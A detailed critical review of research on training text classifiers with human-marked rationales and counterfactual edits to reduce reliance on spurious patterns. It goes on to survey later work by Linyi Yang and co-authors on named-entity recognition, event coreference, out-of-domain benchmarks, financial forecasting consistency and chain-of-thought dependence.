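The team also tested the two corrections separately. Correcting only false rationales gave the best Twitter score, 82.39%, while correcting only missed rationales gave the best in-domain score, 91.06%. The team also credits false-rationale correction with in-domain gains, but that correction scored 89.85% in-domain, below the 90.16% from semi-factuals alone. This looks like a slip, because the paper's next sentence links the in-domain gains to missed rationales.

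The training procedure also needs labelled reviews beyond those in the training set. The team stopped each training run when the error on a validation set of 245 labelled reviews no longer fell. All the methods used this set, so it doesn't favour RDL over the others. But someone with only 50 or 100 labelled reviews could not follow the same procedure.

### Whether the model relies on the right words

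Lu and colleagues also measured how sensitive the models were to rationales and to all other words in the IMDb test reviews. The two scores add up to 1, and the score for rationales was 0.428 for the model trained on 50 reviews and 0.567 for full RDL. They call this a 13.9% increase, but it is a rise of 13.9 percentage points, or about a third. Some of the rise may come from the additional 50 labelled reviews, which can't be ruled out because the team did not report the same measurement for active learning.

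The measurement also uses the same word-importance score that selected the words for correction. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, showed why that can mislead. They trained sentiment classifiers with a penalty whenever the model's attention, one rough measure of which words it uses, differed from human rationales. Attention's agreement with the human marks rose from 35.6 to 78.6, where 100 is perfect agreement. The scores for other measures of word importance barely moved, which suggests that the training changed the model's attention but not much about how it reached its answers.

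RDL is less prone to this problem because it changes the training examples rather than rewarding the model for a good importance score. Confirming the result would still require a second measure.

Ferreira and colleagues also question the theory behind such methods. Over 15 seeds, the attention penalty raised the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on one out-of-domain set of film reviews from 91.0 to 93.1, largely by preventing unusually bad runs. But when they used stricter training to make models rely more on rationales throughout the network, out-of-domain scores fell below those of ordinary training. Rationales may therefore help for some reason other than making models rely more on the marked words. RDL's steadier results are consistent with this, though Ferreira's team tested a different method.

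### What the marking costs

The team calculates that RDL is 27.88 times more efficient than having people write counterfactuals:

$$\frac{300 \times 1707}{183.68 \times 100} = \frac{300}{183.68} \times \frac{1707}{100} \approx 1.63 \times 17.07 \approx 27.88$$

Rewriting a review took 300 seconds on average, and marking one took 183.68. The total was about 142 hours for rewriting and about five hours for marking. But marking is only 1.63 times faster per review. The other factor, 17.07, comes from using 100 reviews instead of 1,707, and the team did not test how well human counterfactuals would work with 100 reviews. Training on 50 unmarked reviews also beat training on human CAD on Twitter, so a similar calculation could make training without any marking look like the most efficient method.

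Even the 1.63 is approximate. The 300 seconds is Kaushik and colleagues' rough figure from pilot runs, and the calculation doesn't separately count the time people spend checking the model's rationales in the second stage.

A team with a limited budget can often label more texts instead of marking rationales. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) introduced this kind of marking for film reviews and found that it roughly doubled the annotation time for three of their four annotators. In *Explaining Why*, a larger study with 332 people, Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues found that labelling a review and marking its rationales took about 2.5 times as long as labelling alone. At that rate, annotators could label 250 reviews in the time they would need to label and mark 100. RDL's active-learning baseline had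 only 100 labelled reviews, so comparing RDL with it doesn't show which is the better use of annotators' time.

Sullivan and colleagues also found that people who agreed almost perfectly on the labels often disagreed about which words justified them. Their agreement on rationales was about 0.3, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some people marked only a few words, and others marked a third of the text. RDL's rules and inspections probably made the marks more uniform, but another group of annotators could still have protected different words.

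### When rationales help

Zaidan's team used rationales in the opposite way from RDL, deleting the marked phrases from copies of each review and training an SVM to be less confident about those copies. With their largest training set, the method raised in-domain accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%.

In *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues used Zaidan's marked reviews to test newer models on much the same out-of-domain sources as Lu's team. They trained BERT and ELECTRA, another pre-trained language model, to predict both the label and the rationales. BERT's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 83.5% on Amazon but fell by about a point on Yelp, where ELECTRA's rose from 79.0% to 84.6%. Rationales for a quarter of the reviews were enough to raise BERT's accuracy on Twitter from 70.6% to 77.8%, compared with 73.2% when all the reviews had rationales.

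The same training did not improve out-of-domain results for natural language inference. Katakkar and colleagues suggest that this is because few words in that task consistently indicate one label. Annotators had marked about 80% of the vocabulary at least once in the inference data, compared with 21% in film reviews. "Amazing" nearly always indicates a positive review, but hardly any word indicates by itself that one sentence follows from another. This is a reason to doubt that RDL would transfer easily to every task, even though people can mark rationales for any task.

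The quality of the marks matters too. In *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021), the best ways of training on rationales raised accuracy by about three points on reading comprehension, one on fact-checking and 0.4 on inference. On the reading task, a model shown only the rationales did better than one shown the whole text, but the advantage disappeared once about 40% of the rationale words were missing. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less damage. RDL's instruction to mark as many rationales as possible therefore seems sensible, though Carton and colleagues did not test sentiment and note that sentiment signals are often scattered and repeated through a text.

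More recent results are mixed. Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, raised F1 on English posts from 0.82 to at most 0.84 by training on rationales, but did not report the variation between runs or an out-of-domain test. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tried four models on six datasets and found that the benefit depended on both the task and the model. In argument recognition, rationales raised BERT's F1 by 14% on topics absent from the training data and by 1% on familiar topics. Two of the other models gained nothing in either case, and ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, had only a small and unreliable gain on familiar topics.

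## What Yang's later research took from the two papers

In the 2021 and 2022 papers, Yang and co-authors tested their methods only on sentiment, where a single word often decides the label. In later papers, Yang and other co-authors tried the same kinds of edits on two harder tasks, and also used small edits to test models instead of training them. The later papers have between two and ten authors, so a resemblance to the earlier work doesn't prove that an idea came from it. Citations are better evidence, and both papers that reuse the training methods cite at least one of the two originals.

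### Finding names in unfamiliar text

Named-entity recognition means labelling the words in a text that name things such as people, places and organisations. In *FactMix*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2022) wanted models trained on a few labelled news sentences to work on other subjects. They give the example "Jane monitored the patient's heart rate". A model trained on medical text may learn to recognise "Jane" as a person partly from "monitored", which won't help it with film reviews.

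FactMix cites both earlier papers and, like RDL, trains on semi-factuals. It doesn't need people to mark rationales, because the training labels already show which words are names. In some copies of the training sentences, the software masks a word outside the names and fills the blank with BERT's top suggestion. In others, it swaps a name for another of the same type. The name-swapping method comes from Zeng and colleagues (2020), who called their copies counterfactuals. Yang's team renamed them semi-facts because the labels stay the same.

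A filter then checks the copies with a changed context and keeps only those in which a model trained on the originals labels every word correctly. This removes faulty copies, but probably also some of the most useful ones. If the model recognises "Jane" only because of "monitored", it will tend to mislabel "Jane" in a copy without that verb, and the filter will discard an example that could have corrected the model.

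The team trained four models on 100 examples per label from Reuters news and tested them on six other subjects, including music, politics and science. Average F1 rose from 22.8 without augmentation to 37.0 with FactMix. The paper describes this 14.19-point gain as an improvement over Zeng's method, but in its own results the gain is over no augmentation, and the gain over Zeng's method is about 1.1 points.

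It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from removing spurious patterns. Changing only the context words gave an average of 36.1 and changing only the names gave 35.9, so either edit alone produced most of the gain. In-domain F1 rose even more, from 58.4 to 83.7. The models trained only on the originals had apparently not learned the task well, and many kinds of extra examples might have helped. The results don't include the random-replacement check that Lu and colleagues used to separate these effects.

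### Counterfactuals written by a language model

*A Rationale-centric Counterfactual Data Augmentation Method for Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution* (Ding, Min and colleagues, 2024) returned to counterfactuals, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to write them. Yang was one of the two corresponding authors. Despite its title, the paper does not cite the 2022 paper on rationales. It does cite the 2021 paper, from which Ding's team took the idea of using MoverScore to check how far an edit strays from the original.

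Event coreference is the task of deciding whether passages in different documents describe the same event. The spurious pattern involves the "trigger", the word that names the event. Two reports of one event often use the same trigger, while reports of different events usually don't, so a model can do well by comparing triggers and ignoring the other details. It may then treat reports that a team "defeated Denmark" and "defeated Spain" on penalties as describing the same event. The rationales are the details that identify an event, such as the participants, time and place.

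The method makes two changes to each pair of passages:

- **Trigger intervention:** GPT-3.5 supplies synonyms for the trigger that look different from it.
- **Context intervention:** GPT-3.5 changes whether the passages describe the same event. If they do, it rewrites one event sentence to describe a different event. If they don't, it writes a new account of one of the two events and paraphrases the sentences around it.

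Each new sentence uses one of the synonyms. A counterfactual made from two unrelated reports is therefore a pair of reports that describe the same event with different triggers, which the original data lacks.

Ding and colleagues measured the results in CoNLL F1, an average of three scores for how well a system groups mentions of the same event. The method raised it from 84.2 to 86.0 on ECB+, a standard collection of news articles, from 67.7 to 70.3 on football reports, and from 82.1 to 84.4 on reports of gun violence. The lower score in each pair comes from the team's rerun of a 2021 system by Held and colleagues. Held's published scores were higher than the rerun on ECB+ (85.7) and gun violence (83.7), and measured against them, the gains are 0.3 and 0.7 points instead of 1.8 and 2.3.

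The out-of-domain gains were larger. A system trained on ECB+ and tested on football reports improved from 42.5 to 49.9, and one trained on the football reports and tested on ECB+ improved from 40.3 to 45.4.

### When counterfactuals keep the shortcut

The team also removed each intervention in turn and retrained the system on ECB+, using fewer pairs than in the main experiment. The table shows how often the triggers matched in training pairs that describe the same event.

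| Training data | Number of pairs | Same-event pairs with matching triggers | CoNLL F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 14,300 | 70.0% | 83.2 |
| With counterfactuals, triggers not varied | 42,800 | 91.4% | 82.9 |
| With counterfactuals, looser edits | 42,800 | 19.9% | 84.0 |
| With counterfactuals, full method | 42,800 | 19.9% | 85.0 |

Without the trigger intervention, a new account of an event keeps the old trigger, so nearly every same-event pair the method adds has matching triggers. The system trained on this data scored 0.3 points lower than the one trained only on original pairs, of which there were a third as many. Ding and colleagues conclude that the counterfactuals worsened the bias towards matching triggers.

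That is plausible, but the percentages cover only the same-event pairs. The unvaried method also turns same-event pairs into different-event pairs that keep their matching triggers, which should weaken the pattern. The team doesn't report how often triggers match among different-event pairs, and the 0.3-point fall could be chance. The 2.1-point gap between varying the triggers and not varying them is firmer evidence. It suggests that a counterfactual with the right label can still help little if it leaves a shortcut in place. The 2021 method may have the same fault when it changes "her" to "their" only in the positive copy of a review.

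Keeping the edits small also helped. When the team let GPT-3.5 change more of the text, the score was a point lower than with the full method. The average MoverScore fell only from 0.73 to 0.69. Both figures are well above the 0.55 cut-off that Yang's team used in 2021, so most of the looser edits would have passed that filter.

In an appendix, Ding and colleagues compare their method with RM-CT, the word-deleting technique from 2021. To adapt RM-CT, they replaced an identifying detail, such as a participant, with a placeholder and relabelled the pair as describing different events. For the opposite change, they took a matching passage from the training data. RM-CT lowered the score from 83.2 to 81.1, while the new method raised it to 85.0. Ding and colleagues point out that removing a detail seldom makes a report describe a different event, so many of the new labels were wrong. Howard and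 colleagues had found a similar fault in the film reviews. The comparison doesn't include REP-CT, the replacement technique that was the stronger half of the 2021 method.

Using more counterfactuals per original didn't help either. On football reports, adding one raised a related score from 59.6 to 64.4, but adding five raised it only to 62.8.

### From sentiment to eight tasks

In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) continued the out-of-domain testing rather than the work on training methods. They cite the 2022 paper among studies that cover only one or a few tasks. GLUE-X covers eight, including sentiment, inference, paraphrase and grammar. They trained models on GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks, and tested them on datasets from other sources (13 according to the published abstract, 15 according to the preprint).

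The team evaluated 21 models, which on average scored about a fifth lower out of domain than in domain. The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6, while people fell from 87.1 to 80.1. Sentiment transferred best, with ELECTRA-large falling only from 97.3% to 94.7%. Its score for judging grammar fell from 74.3 to 37.9, on a scale where 0 is chance. Yang had therefore tested the two remedies on the task where the problem was mildest.

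GLUE-X also cites the 2021 paper and reuses its word-importance score, but leaves out the division by the original output. The team used the score to compare the words that models relied on with the rationales people had marked in IMDb, Yelp and Amazon reviews. The overlap, measured by F1 out of 100, was low for every model. RoBERTa-large had the lowest, 11.5, although it scored 93.1% on out-of-domain sentiment. ELECTRA-small had the highest, 20.5, and scored 89.4%.

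This is some evidence against the idea behind RDL, that models transfer better when they rely on the words people consider important. The result may be partly due to the measurement, though, because the score underrates opinion words when a review contains many of them. On inference examples, which are much shorter, RoBERTa-large had the second-highest overlap of the 19 models compared.

### Edits as tests of consistency

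Yang, Ma and Zhang (2023), in *Measuring Consistency in Text-based Financial Forecasting Models*, returned to finance, the subject of Yang's 2020 work on explaining merger predictions. Their tool, FinTrust, tests models that use transcripts of earnings calls to predict whether a company's share price will rise or fall. (A separate benchmark for large language models, by Hu, Hu and colleagues, is also called *FinTrust*.) The paper's discussion of spurious patterns cites Kaushik's counterfactual reviews rather than either of Yang's two papers, but FinTrust makes similar edits.

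One edit reverses the meaning, for instance by changing a decrease in the cost of raw materials to an increase, and should reverse the prediction. The other three should leave the prediction unchanged: reordering the parts of a sentence, joining two transcripts with the same label, and replacing references to the company with the name of the most valuable company in its industry. The team tested four models over four forecasting periods. On average, reversing the meaning changed the prediction only about 11% of the time.

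The models did much better on the other edits, but that is a poor sign when they so rarely respond to a change of meaning. FinTrust averages the four results into one consistency score. A program that ignored the text and always predicted a rise would fail the reversal test and pass the other three, for a score of 0.75. All four models scored lower than that in every period, with a high of 0.739. The average therefore favors models that don't respond to edits, so the separate results are more informative. Even before any edits, the models were barely better than guessing, with average accuracies between 51.5% and 55.5%.

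### Whether reasoning steps determine the answer

In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked whether a language model's answer depends, as it should, on its chain of thought, the steps it writes before answering. This is close to the 2021 paper's question of whether a model's answer depends on what should determine it. They cite that paper, but their interventions follow other researchers' work on whether written reasoning reflects how a model reaches its answer.

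Bao's team measured the effect of the steps as

$$\mathrm{ATE} = E(Y \mid Z, do(X)) - E(Y \mid Z)$$

where $Z$ is the instruction, $X$ the steps and $Y$ the answer. $do(X)$ means that the researchers replace the steps themselves, with either correct or corrupted ones. The average treatment effect, or ATE, is the resulting change in accuracy. They also held the steps fixed and changed the instruction, either by rewording it or by adding a hint that pointed to a wrong answer.

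On school-level word problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy depended on the written steps, as one would hope. Correct steps raised it from 74.2% to 100% and corrupted steps lowered it to 1.8%, while changes to the instruction had no significant effect. On addition, neither correct nor corrupted steps made a significant difference, but a misleading hint lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 22.8%. The hint acted much like a spurious pattern, and the written steps did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

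Only four of 24 combinations of model and task showed the desired pattern, in which the steps affect the answer and the instruction has no separate effect. GPT-4 added six-digit numbers correctly after writing incorrect steps in 74.4% of cases. Giving GPT-3.5 two worked examples raised the average effect of the steps from 0.208 to 0.251 and lowered that of the instruction from 0.122 to 0.059. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

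### Changing one fact at a time

*KnowDR-REC*, a 2026 benchmark that the ACL Anthology lists under Linyi Yang, applies a similar test to models that handle both images and text. It tests whether a model can find the part of an image that a description refers to when the description requires outside knowledge. It has 1,042 correct descriptions and matched incorrect ones that differ in a single entity, relation or time. Because only one fact changes, a model that gives the same answer to both versions has failed to account for it.

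Tests of 18 models suggested that high scores often depended on visual shortcuts rather than understanding the description. The edits resemble counterfactuals because one small change makes a correct description incorrect, but they are used only for testing. Yang is the sixth of seven authors, and the resemblance alone is weak evidence that the idea came from the film-review work.

### Papers that share only an aim

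Yang has also tried to make models more dependable by other means. In *Learning to Generalize for Cross-domain QA* (2023), Niu, Yang and colleagues offer an alternative to data augmentation, which they say makes training take more resources. They combined prompts with a training procedure that adjusts a question-answering model's final layer before the rest, and they report average F1 gains of 4.5% to 7.9% over earlier methods.

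*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024), on which Yang is the eighth of ten authors, is less closely related to Yang's two earlier papers. It reduces harmful answers by adjusting the model parameters associated with them, using one example and a few training steps. The two earlier papers changed the training data, and the training procedure then adjusted the parameters.

*ResearStudio* (2025), by Yang and Yixuan Weng, has more in common with RDL because people correct the system. It is software for AI agents that carry out research tasks, and it records their plan in a document that the user can watch. The user can pause the agent, edit its plan or code, and let it continue. These corrections redirect a task in progress, whereas corrections in RDL become training examples and change the model. The main reported result is a leading score on GAIA, a benchmark for AI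 assistants, but the system was fully autonomous in that test, so the score is not evidence that human correction helps.
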